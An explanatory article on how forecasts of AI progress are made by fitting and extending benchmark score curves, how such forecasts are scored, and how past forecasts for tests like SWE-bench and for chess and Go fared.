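# The track record of forecasts made by extrapolating AI benchmark curves

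## How a benchmark curve becomes a forecast, and how the forecast is scored

Benchmark extrapolation is a way of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster plots the scores that AI systems have reached on a standard test against time, fits a line or curve to them, and extends it to estimate a future score or the date when a score will be reached. Computer scientists did this with chess ratings in the 1990s, and researchers now do it with tests of mathematics, programming and computer security. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, treats trend extrapolation as one of four main ways of estimating when AI will match people at most work, alongside surveys of experts, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

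### Benchmarks and their scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. The usable scale does not always run from 0 to 100. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that blind guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, and that errors in a test can keep every system below 100%.

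A score can also be a rating based on comparisons with other AI systems. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two systems and pick the one they prefer, and the site turns these votes into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Elo ratings have no upper limit, which is useful for forecasting. But Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that a rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of systems it was measured against, and the pool changes as new systems join.

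RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, uses a scale on which 0 is the performance of the code a system starts from and 1 is that of human experts. Scores can exceed 1, but the maximum is unclear. Pimpale and colleagues put it at 1.67, while the research group Epoch AI calculated 1.82 in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Epoch AI also found that some people had forecast scores above its maximum, probably because they had not considered that there was one. Finally, a score can be a length of human working time. An AI system's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it, at which the system succeeds half the time.

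Each of these numbers depends on more than the AI system. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists the other factors: the version of the test, the prompts and tools around the system, the computing budget for each attempt, the judge who marks the answers, and the date. Their effect can be large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple set-up that Pimpale and colleagues wrote, and 62.2% in the best public set-up that used the same model.

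### From scores to a date

The forecast that Pimpale and colleagues made in February 2025 shows the steps in order. They collected scores by running 17 models through their own set-up and adding the best results from public leaderboards. Then they picked out the frontier systems, those that no earlier system had outscored. The frontier score on any date is the best that any system had reached by then. It shows what AI can do at all, whereas an average over all systems also depends on how many weak ones came out that year.

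The forecaster next chooses whether to plot scores against training compute, the amount of calculation used to build each system, or against release date. Compute is more plausibly a cause of progress, but developers no longer publish it for most leading systems. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used release date to stand in for both greater computing power and better methods.

They then fitted a straight line relating release date to Chatbot Arena rating and an S-shaped curve relating rating to benchmark score. Extending both gave a forecast for January 2026 of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for well-tuned systems and 54% for systems in the plain set-up. The same curves can also give the date when systems would reach a chosen score, such as 90%.

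Pimpale and colleagues estimated ranges for those dates by bootstrapping, which means they refit the curves on thousands of random resamples of the data and measured how much the dates changed. The ranges reflect uncertainty about where the curve lies, assuming it is the right kind of curve. They don't account for the possibility that the test changes or that progress speeds up or stalls. Costa objects to forecasts with narrow ranges that readers assume cover these possibilities, and the objection seems right.

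### Extrapolation, judgement and backtest

Pimpale and colleagues published mechanical extrapolations for 2026, meaning numbers read off a fitted curve with no adjustment by the forecaster. The forecaster still chooses which scores to include in the fit, and that choice alone accounts for the 33-point difference between their two forecasts for the same test and month.

In a trend-informed judgement, a person looks at the curve, or at least at the latest scores, and then settles on a number. The best-documented example is a survey that the website AI Digest ran between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded, predicting among other things the best scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later read some respondents' reasons for their forecasts on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some had set the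 trend aside because the tasks looked hard, or because they expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores. The median forecast was 62%, and the outcome was 82%. That error is some evidence about the forecasters' adjustments, but little evidence about how well the curve itself predicts scores.

Then there is the backtest, in which a researcher fits a method on data up to some past date and checks it against what followed. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted on the earliest group and predicted the next, then fitted on the first two and predicted the one after, and so on, over six benchmarks. They compared six methods. The typical error on frontier models ran from about 8 percentage points for the best method to about 20 for the worst, and the route they went on to use scored 9.5. (The measure is the root-mean-square error: square each miss,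 average the squares, take the square root.)

A backtest is quick and easy to run, and much better than no test, but whoever designs it already knows how things turned out. A researcher can try several methods and report the best one, or choose a start date that flatters the result. Ho and colleagues say that they deliberately chose the least favourable start date, September 2024, just before the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They found that extrapolating their own combined scale from that date would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

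Information from after the cut-off can also leak into a forecast. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which tests AI systems as forecasters, guards against this by using questions set at a past date and limiting the systems' searches to material that appeared before that date.

A good fit to past data is even weaker evidence, because it involves no prediction. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that a coming plateau is as plausible as continued exponential growth. The paper acknowledges that it evaluated its curves only on the data used to fit them, and that the rival exponential estimate, from the research organisation METR, has the same limitation. The paper's curves also have more adjustable parameters than METR's, so a close fit is less impressive.

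A track record that pools backtests of curve extrapolations with live human judgements overstates how much the curves outperform people. Backtests tend to look good because they are made with hindsight, while the live judgements include every bad guess. A meaningful comparison uses live forecasts of both kinds, made over the same period and about the same benchmarks.

### Measuring the miss

In an invented example, the best score on a benchmark is 50% on 1 January. A researcher extends the curve and forecasts 70% for the following 1 January. The best score on that date is 80%.

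The level error is the forecast minus the outcome. Here it is 70 minus 80, so the forecast was 10 points too low. To judge whether that is good, we can compare it with the no-change baseline, which forecasts that the latest score, here 50%, will stay the same. The baseline misses by 30 points, so the curve's error is two thirds smaller. Any method worth using has to beat this baseline. That seems like a low bar for a frontier score, because a record can only stay the same or rise, so the baseline is always either right or too low.

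A no-change baseline can be harder to beat than it sounds. In a related setting, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, followed fixed models on questions from successive years and found that carrying the latest score forward cut the average error by about a third, compared with averaging all past scores. Methods that modelled the trend did better still on monthly data. On real frontier scores, the baseline's error can depend heavily on which score counts as the latest. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, about 7 points above the outcome of 80.9%. When the survey opened, the record was 55%, so the no-change baseline missed by 26 points. A few weeks later OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of 71.7%, and a baseline using that score missed by only 9. The forecasters' error was therefore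 about 19 points smaller than the first baseline's but only about 2 points smaller than the second's.

The timing error is how much earlier or later than forecast a given score arrived. If, in the invented case, a system first passed 70% on 1 September and the researcher had forecast the next 1 January, the score came four months early. The error can also be expressed as a speed. Progress that was forecast to take twelve months took eight, so it ran at 1.5 times the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses such a multiplier and concludes that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

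A forecast can have a large level error and a small timing error, or the reverse. Where a curve is steep, a miss of twenty points may amount to a couple of months, while near the top of a test, where the curve has flattened, a miss of two points may amount to a year. When a forecast is too high, its timing error can't be fully measured until the score is reached. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. The best score then was 74.5%, and at the end of the year it was still only 80.9%, so by that point the forecast was at least half a year too early and the error was still growing.

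Forecasters often give a range as well as a single number, and ranges need a different check, called calibration. If a forecaster gives many ranges, each with an 80% chance of containing the outcome, about eight in ten should contain it. If the invented researcher had given a range of 60% to 78%, the outcome of 80% would have fallen just outside it. That miss alone would not show poor calibration, since about one range in five should miss, but six misses in ten would suggest it. However, ten benchmarks in a single year are not ten independent trials, because one strong new model can push all of them past their ranges in the same week.

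A scored case needs the same entries every time, or the cases cannot be compared. For the invented one they would read as follows.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Who forecast | One researcher |
| When | 1 January, year 1 |
| From what data | Frontier scores on one benchmark up to that day, the latest being 50% |
| By what method | Mechanical extrapolation |
| Value forecast | 70% on 1 January, year 2 |
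| Outcome | 80% |
| Level error | 10 points too low (no-change baseline: 30 too low) |
| Timing error | 70% arrived four months earlier than forecast |

A few weeks' difference in when a forecast was made can matter. The AI Digest survey also covered FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, people who answered before the o3 announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was below the 24% o3 had already scored by the end of 2024. People who answered after the announcement forecast much higher scores. A record dated only "survey, winter 2024–25" would combine forecasts that were overtaken within weeks with forecasts from people who had seen the news.

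### Which forecasts anyone can score

Most old predictions about AI cannot be scored. A forecast needs a named test, a date and a number, and a prediction like "Machines will reason like people within a generation" has none of them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead in all fields and found little. Forecasters had stated their claims too vaguely or had seldom said how confident they were, the information needed to check the forecasts was often hard to find, and in most cases there was no baseline to compare with. Sarma and colleagues describe past predictions of human-level AI as mostly informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, suggest that the vague target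 may explain why most such forecasts did badly.

Even when a forecast specifies a test, a date and a number, the actual outcome can be hard to establish. Epoch AI first recorded a score of 66.3% for the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error from about 6 points to about 13. On RE-Bench, the recorded outcome of 1.13 came from one model on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that other models would have done better.

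These requirements also skew the record towards short-term forecasts. Most scorable benchmark predictions are for about a year ahead, partly because few tests stay useful for longer. Sarma and colleagues caution that a forecaster who is well calibrated on precise, short-term questions may be badly calibrated on vague, long-term ones.

### Which forecasts people remember

The surviving cases are not a fair sample either. The famous success is the extrapolation of chess ratings in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook. Gruetzemacher and colleagues feature it prominently and credit it with predicting the year in which a computer would overtake the best human player. Nobody has kept a list of the other curves that people drew in 1995. The famous miss concerns MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, where the 2022 result of 50.3% was in the far tail of what forecasters had thought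 possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents this miss as part of a general pattern in which forecasts consistently underestimate near-term progress. But the 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, both the survey's and *AI 2027*'s, were too high.

Even the person who made a forecast needs a written record to check it reliably. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, reported that her answers had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Her impression was that she had made the opposite errors in earlier years, but she could not check this because she had registered no clear predictions then.

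The published record probably also leaves out some bad forecasts. A researcher who fits a curve and gets an absurd date has good reason not to publish it, and an unpublished forecast never counts as a miss. The remedy is to record forecasts in advance and grade all of them. The State of AI Report, an annual review, does this with its predictions for the coming year, though not all of them concern test scores. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report grades its own forecasts, which is a weakness, but it does publish its misses.

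## Fitting a curve and extending it

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% two years ago, 40% a year ago and 60% today. To forecast the next few years, someone has to decide what to plot the scores against and what kind of curve to draw through them. Three scores do little to settle either choice, and real benchmark curves often don't have many more. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted curves to the frontier scores on five well-known tests, with between seven and ten points for each.

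### Time or compute

The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues compared release date and training compute as the horizontal axis. When they predicted the scores of all models directly from one of these variables, the typical error was 10.2 percentage points with compute and 14.6 with release date. For frontier models alone, the errors were nearly equal (11.9 and 12.5). When they first predicted a model's Chatbot Arena rating and then its score from that rating, release date gave about half the error of compute. Few models in each test window were on the frontier, and some windows covered only two months, so differences of a point or two mean little.

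Calendar date probably predicts scores so well because the compute behind leading models has grown at a fairly steady rate. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. While this growth stays steady, plotting scores against date is nearly the same as plotting them against the logarithm of compute.

Using compute has other drawbacks besides the shortage of published figures. A forecaster who wants a score for a given year must also forecast how much compute developers will use by then, and errors in either forecast affect the result. Raw compute figures can also overstate how good a model should be, because developers often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more text than is efficient for training. To correct for this, Pimpale and colleagues converted each figure into the smallest amount of compute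 that should have given the same result. Their figures still leave out the further training after the main run and the compute a model uses while answering, which matters a great deal for reasoning models.

Some researchers instead use an axis of model loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of ordinary text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds closely to ability across model sizes and designs, as long as the training text stays the same. Frontier scores come from companies that use different and mostly secret training text, so loss is little help to an outside forecaster.

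So forecasters usually fit scores against dates. Such a curve doesn't account for why scores rise. If companies cut their spending on compute, it will continue at the old pace, and the forecaster will notice only when new scores fall short.

### Lines, exponentials and S-curves

The simplest shape is a straight line, p = a + bt, where p is the score, t is the time in years, and the forecaster picks a and b to fit the data. In the example b is 20 points a year. The line gives 80% after one more year, 100% after two and an impossible 120% after three.

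An exponential curve, p = a × exp(bt), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, multiplies the score by the same factor every year. Its doubling time is constant at ln 2 / b, where ln is the natural logarithm. Fitted to the example, it gives an impossible 109% after one year, so it is unsuitable for percentages already well above zero. Forecasters keep it for quantities with no upper limit, such as compute or the time horizon. For time horizons, however, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argues for an S-shaped curve.

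The usual shape for percentages is the logistic curve, an S that rises slowly from 0, climbs fastest at 50% and levels off towards 100%:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

A logistic curve is easiest to fit on the logit scale, where it becomes a straight line. The logit of a score p, written as a fraction, is ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds of getting a question right. The forecaster converts the scores to logits, fits a line and converts the results back to scores. The scores of 20%, 40% and 60% have logits of about −1.39, −0.41 and 0.41. The best line through them rises by 0.90 a year, so the odds of a correct answer multiply by about 2.4 every year. Extending the line gives 79% one year after the last score and 90% after two years.

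The logit scale has some advantages. It keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%. It treats gains near the top of a test as harder than gains in the middle, which matches experience. A step from 50% to 60% is about as large as one from 90% to 93%. It can also help when a harder test replaces an easier one. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gap between the two tests was roughly constant on the logit scale but not on a plain or logarithmic one, though six systems are too few to show that this holds in general.

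The logit scale works poorly at the ends. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no logit, and small differences near zero become large. Going from one correct answer in a hundred to two moves the logit about as much as going from 40% to 57%. On a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%, the curve should start at 25% instead of zero.

For a test whose errors keep every system below 100%, the forecaster can set a lower ceiling L:

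p = L / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

The fitting works as before, with ln(p/(L−p)) in place of the logit. With a ceiling L of 90%, the example gives 76% after one year and 84% after two.

| Shape fitted to 20%, 40%, 60% | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 80% | 100% | 120% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 79% | 90% | 96% |
| Logistic, ceiling 90% | 76% | 84% | 88% |

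After one year the three forecasts are within 4 points of each other. On a test of 500 questions, luck alone can move a score by about 2 points, so an outcome of 78% would be only weak evidence against any of them. After two years the forecasts are 16 points apart. The dates they predict for reaching a score spread out even faster. The straight line reaches 85% in 15 months, the ordinary logistic in 17 and the one with the lower ceiling in 26. Pimpale and colleagues had the same problem with real data. Their best guess for when AI would match human experts on RE-Bench was December 2026, but their 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

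Past scores don't always show which curve a forecaster should extend. Krakauer compared a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve, an S whose upper half is more drawn out than its lower half. The comparison used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. Lower values are better, and by a common rule of thumb a gap of less than 2 means little. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the logistic beat the line by about 13. On MATH the line beat the logistic by 7.5, and on MMLU all three shapes came within 1.1 of each other. The MATH result shows a limit of this comparison, because the line best describes past scores but will pass 100% if extended far enough.

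### Why early scores don't show the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why it is so hard to tell early on where an S-curve will level off. A logistic curve follows the rule

growth = k × y × (1 − y/L)

where y is the current level, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the last factor is close to 1 and the ceiling has almost no effect. Take one test on which AI systems will level off at 50% and another on which they will reach 100%. When the score is 2%, the last factor is 0.96 on one test and 0.98 on the other, and ordinary noise hides the difference. By the time the score is 25%, the factors are 0.5 and 0.75 and the curves have visibly parted.

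This is the favourable case because it assumes that progress slows as the logistic formula prescribes. Sandberg and colleagues also describe S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling and only then slow. Below that point, curves with very different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited, perfect measurements could not distinguish them. Fitting a logistic formula to such data would still produce a ceiling, but that number would come from the formula's assumption about how growth slows.

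In the running example, a small change in one score can move the fitted ceiling a lot. A logistic curve with a free ceiling can pass exactly through 20%, 40% and 60%, and it levels off at 80%. If today's score were 64% instead of 60%, the ceiling would be 100%, and at 56% it would be 67%. On a test of 100 questions, a score could easily be four points higher or lower by chance.

The errors also tend to be underestimates. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, warns that fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues observe that ceilings estimated before the curve's midpoint tend to be about twice the current level. A July 2020 paper that used logistic curves predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

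Knowing something about the process beforehand helps, though perhaps less than it first appears. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the lower half of a logistic curve whose ceiling was 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average was 1.04. But they had assumed that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centered on the true value, so part of the accuracy came from that assumption. They add that the estimate from a single trial is far less certain than the average of 500.

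Benchmark forecasters have an advantage over epidemic forecasters because a percentage can't exceed 100, and they should build that limit into their curves. Krakauer's fit for HumanEval, a programming test, had a ceiling of 104%. The real ceiling may be below 100%, and since the curve contains so little information about how far below, finding out requires checking the test for faulty questions. Sandberg and colleagues and *Forecasting* both pass on the advice to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling. For a percentage, that will often mean assuming 100%, which avoids the usual bias but gives forecasts that are too high on a test with many errors. Publishing the forecast under two or three ceilings seems better. In the example, the forecasts for the second year would be 84% and 90%, which would show readers how much the assumption matters.

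### How fitted curves have done in backtests

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested S-curve forecasts on saved intermediate versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B. They fitted a logistic curve to its scores against the logarithm of the number of training steps, using only the first 80,000 steps, and then forecast its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts missed by an average of 5.5 points, with errors ranging from almost nothing on OpenBookQA, a science test, to 12.9 points on CommonsenseQA. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a passage, the curve fitted the early scores well but the forecast still missed by 10.5 points.

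They did better with a finer measure of progress. They gave the model worked solutions and recorded how well it predicted each successive word, which changes smoothly even while the model can't yet solve the problems. Forecasts based on this measure missed by 2.4 points on average. The method requires the model's word-by-word probabilities, which outsiders generally can't get for the leading commercial systems. Their task was also easier than forecasting the frontier, since the model, its design and its training text all stayed the same. They didn't include a no-change forecast in the comparison, so the results don't show how much any of the curves added.

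Extrapolation is less reliable when the curve has to run across different models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined two existing collections of models trained at many sizes. For most individual tasks, it found no predictable relation between size and score. Some scores rose and then fell, some showed no trend, and some jumped. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that as few as 39% of the tasks in that work scaled reliably. The authors allow that better measurement might improve this. Still, a forecaster who picks a single benchmark and assumes its curve will be regular will often be wrong.

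Thomas and colleagues ran the widest comparison of forecasting methods, using 19 open models and 12 collections of dated questions. Each method predicted a model's score on the next period's questions from its scores on questions from at least five earlier years or twelve earlier months. They ran a similar test using published results for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that adds new problems every month. The methods ranged from an average of all past scores to Chronos-2, a large neural network trained by other researchers to continue time series of any kind.

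| Average miss, in percentage points | 12 collections, yearly | 10 of the 12, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score carried forward | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Straight line | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Weighted average favouring recent scores | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Extending a straight line did worse than repeating the latest score on yearly data, slightly better on monthly data and no better on LiveCodeBench. Chronos-2 did best on the first two by small margins, but did worse than repeating the latest score on the third. These scores come from fixed models tested on new questions, so they drift in either direction. Frontier scores only rise, so a trend should be more useful there. Still, the comparison suggests that an elaborate method adds little accuracy when the series is short.

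### Scores that stay flat and then jump

All these methods need scores that have already started to change. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large models did much better. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion.

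Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how flat scores can mislead even a model's own developers. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the obstacle. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, and it succeeded.

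In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability q, independently of the others, and the test gives credit only if all n digits are right. The expected score is then qⁿ. For a ten-digit answer, as q rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. The underlying skill improves by the same amount at each step, but the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. On a 100-question test, the model with q at 50% would score zero about nine times out of ten.

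To check this, they rescored GPT-3's answers on the arithmetic tasks by how many digits needed correcting, and the jump became a smooth rise. When they wrote many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also went through the jumps that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that more than 92% of them appeared under just two scoring rules. These were exact match, as in the digits example, and multiple choice, where a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general argument that if a hidden skill rises smoothly with a model's size but the test awards a point only above some threshold, the score can leap from 0 to 1 at that threshold.

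The argument is convincing for arithmetic, but later work has weakened it as an explanation for every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of Chinese exam questions. Alongside the all-or-nothing score, it used two smooth ones, including the probability the model gave to the right option. Under all three scores, performance improved suddenly once the model's loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of small models' output also changed abruptly, at the same moment in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still can't say which ones reflect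 a real change in a model's internal workings.

A forecaster can leave that question open and check whether some finer measure was already moving while the score was flat, as accuracy on single digits was in the digits example. Suppose the first three models came out a year apart and scored 0.1%, 0.6% and 3%. A straight line gives about 4% for next year and 5% for the year after, when the true figures will be 11% and 35%. A line on the logit scale gives 14% and 47%, which is too high but much closer. Extending the accuracy on single digits would get both years right. The logit line works only if the test is large enough to measure a score of 0.1%, because a score of zero has no logit to fit.

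Even a finer measure may not show when scores will rise. Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation themselves. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss was improving while the scores stayed near chance, but they saw no way to predict the timing of the rise from the loss. That prediction requires knowing how the finer measure translates into the final score, and for most tasks nobody has a formula as simple as the one for digits. The problem is worst for new and difficult benchmarks, on which every system starts near zero. The early curve then gives no basis for a date, so a forecaster has to use easier tests of the same skill, or partial credit if the test awards any.

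## Games: chess, Go and Atari

A forecaster who extends ratings must guess how fast the machines' rating will rise and how strong the best human is on the same scale. Ratings have no ceiling, so the forecaster does not have to guess where the curve will level off.

The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 200 points higher should therefore average a score of about 0.76 per game.

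A rating gap is the logit of the expected score, rescaled, so small changes in a score near 0% or 100% change the estimated gap a lot. A program that wins 99.8% of its games against a rival is about 1,080 points ahead, while one that wins 99.6% is about 960 ahead, so two games in a thousand change the estimate by 120 points.

### Chess

Chess programs improved at a fairly steady rate for forty years. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, rated the best machine at 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, and at over 2700 in 1997, a world champion's. That is a gain of about 46 points a year. Moravec credited it to a handful of good ideas and a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could examine. That increase is about 23 doublings, or about 80 points per doubling, though the ideas account for some of the gain.

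Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, tried to measure how much deeper search alone improved a chess program's play. He and Joe Condon built Belle, a chess machine whose special circuits could examine 160,000 positions a second by 1980, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. In the late 1970s he had one copy of Belle play another that differed only in searching one ply deeper (a ply is a move by one side). Over twenty games, the three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, and the four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, the extra ply was worth about 240 points in the first match and about 170 in the second. With so few games, the difference between those gains could easily be luck. Thompson then played every depth from four to nine plies against every other, and found that the gain per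 ply shrank once ratings passed about 2000.

Monty Newborn, another computer-chess researcher, had suggested a simpler rule of 100 rating points for each doubling of speed. An extra ply multiplies the positions to examine by about 5.5, which takes two and a half doublings, so by this rule a ply is worth about 250 points. Newborn thought the relation stayed nearly linear up to a rating of about 2500.

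The projected date of a machine champion depends heavily on where the rating curve flattens. Belle's rating was probably about 2300 when it searched eight plies, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion from 1985, peaked at 2851. By Newborn's rule a machine needed about five more doublings, which at one every two years meant the early 1990s. Thompson allowed for the flattening and estimated in the early 1980s that a program would be world class at 12 or 13 plies, which works out at ten to twelve more doublings and a date after 2000. He later described the calculation as very rough, and he named no year, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

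In 1995, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict that programs would reach the world champion's level in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May of that year, by 3½ games to 2½. The forecast had the right year, but partly by luck. One more half-point for Kasparov would have tied the match. Programs were gaining 46 rating points a year, so a 100-point error in either side's estimated strength would have moved the predicted date by about two years. Russell and Norvig were also forecasting only two years ahead, from thirty years of data.

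Predictions made without a curve could be much less accurate. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had no series of ratings to extend when they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Their forecast was 29 years too early. On Moravec's figures, programs would have had to gain about 190 rating points a year to reach champion level by 1968, four times the pace they achieved.

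Ratings kept climbing after Deep Blue. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, looked for sudden jumps in the ratings that the Swedish Chess Computer Association published between 1984 and 2018. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* reports none worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress was regular except for a notable jump, worth four years, in 2008. By July 2020 the association rated the best program at 3558, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Moravec's 46 points a year, extended from 2700 in 1997, gives about 3760 for that date. This is 200 points too high, or four to five years too early, which is good for a forecast over 23 years. The comparison is loose because the two series come from different pools of opponents.

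### Go

Amateur Go players are ranked in dan, and each dan is worth one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places before the game. Around 2010, programs were gaining more than one dan a year. On KGS, an online Go server, the program Zen19 held 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to a blog post by Chris Ball forwarded to a mailing list in *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (Leitl, 2012). *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, equates the highest professional rank with an amateur 9 dan. Zen19 therefore had four ranks to go, and at four ranks every three years it would have reached the top in 2015. Hiroshi Yamashita, who writes Go programs, had extended the trend in 2011 and also predicted superhuman play for 2015.

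A calculation from computing power gave a very different date. In August 2008 the program MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. One of its programmers mentioned that doubling the computation produced a 63% win rate against the unimproved version. Hearn, in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, worked out what this implied:

- A 63% win rate is worth about half a stone, so one stone takes two doublings.
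- Two doublings take about four years at the usual pace of hardware.
- Kim expected a hard game at eight stones, so the gap was about eight stones, or 32 years.

That put the forecast at roughly 2040. A 63% win rate after each doubling is a gain of about 92 Elo points, close to Newborn's figure for chess, but Go programs started much further behind.

Hearn pointed out that the calculation left out better algorithms, which he guessed might take a decade off. He also found 32 years surprisingly long, since ten felt reasonable. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Grace found that gains from better algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If Go followed that pattern, Hearn's 32 years would shrink to between 16 and 21, moving the date to between 2024 and 2029.

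In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Huang, 2016) reported the result on 27 January 2016. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. Hearn's calculated date was 24 years too late, and even with Grace's correction it would have been at least eight years too late. Hearn's intuitive guess of ten years was off by only about two years, and Yamashita's forecast was off by one.

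Yamashita's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the trend he extended soon stalled. *Notch one more for computers* (Wei) describes how the program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, in March 2013. Crazy Stone had a four-stone handicap, so the win puts it at about 5½ dan. Nearly three years later, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) presented a program from Facebook that played at about 5 dan on KGS. A forecaster who drew a new line from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2015 would have reached 9 dan in 2021. Including the 7 dan that an experimental version of Zen briefly held in January 2016 would have given 2018 instead. The extrapolation was accurate only if the forecaster stopped collecting data in 2011 or 2012.

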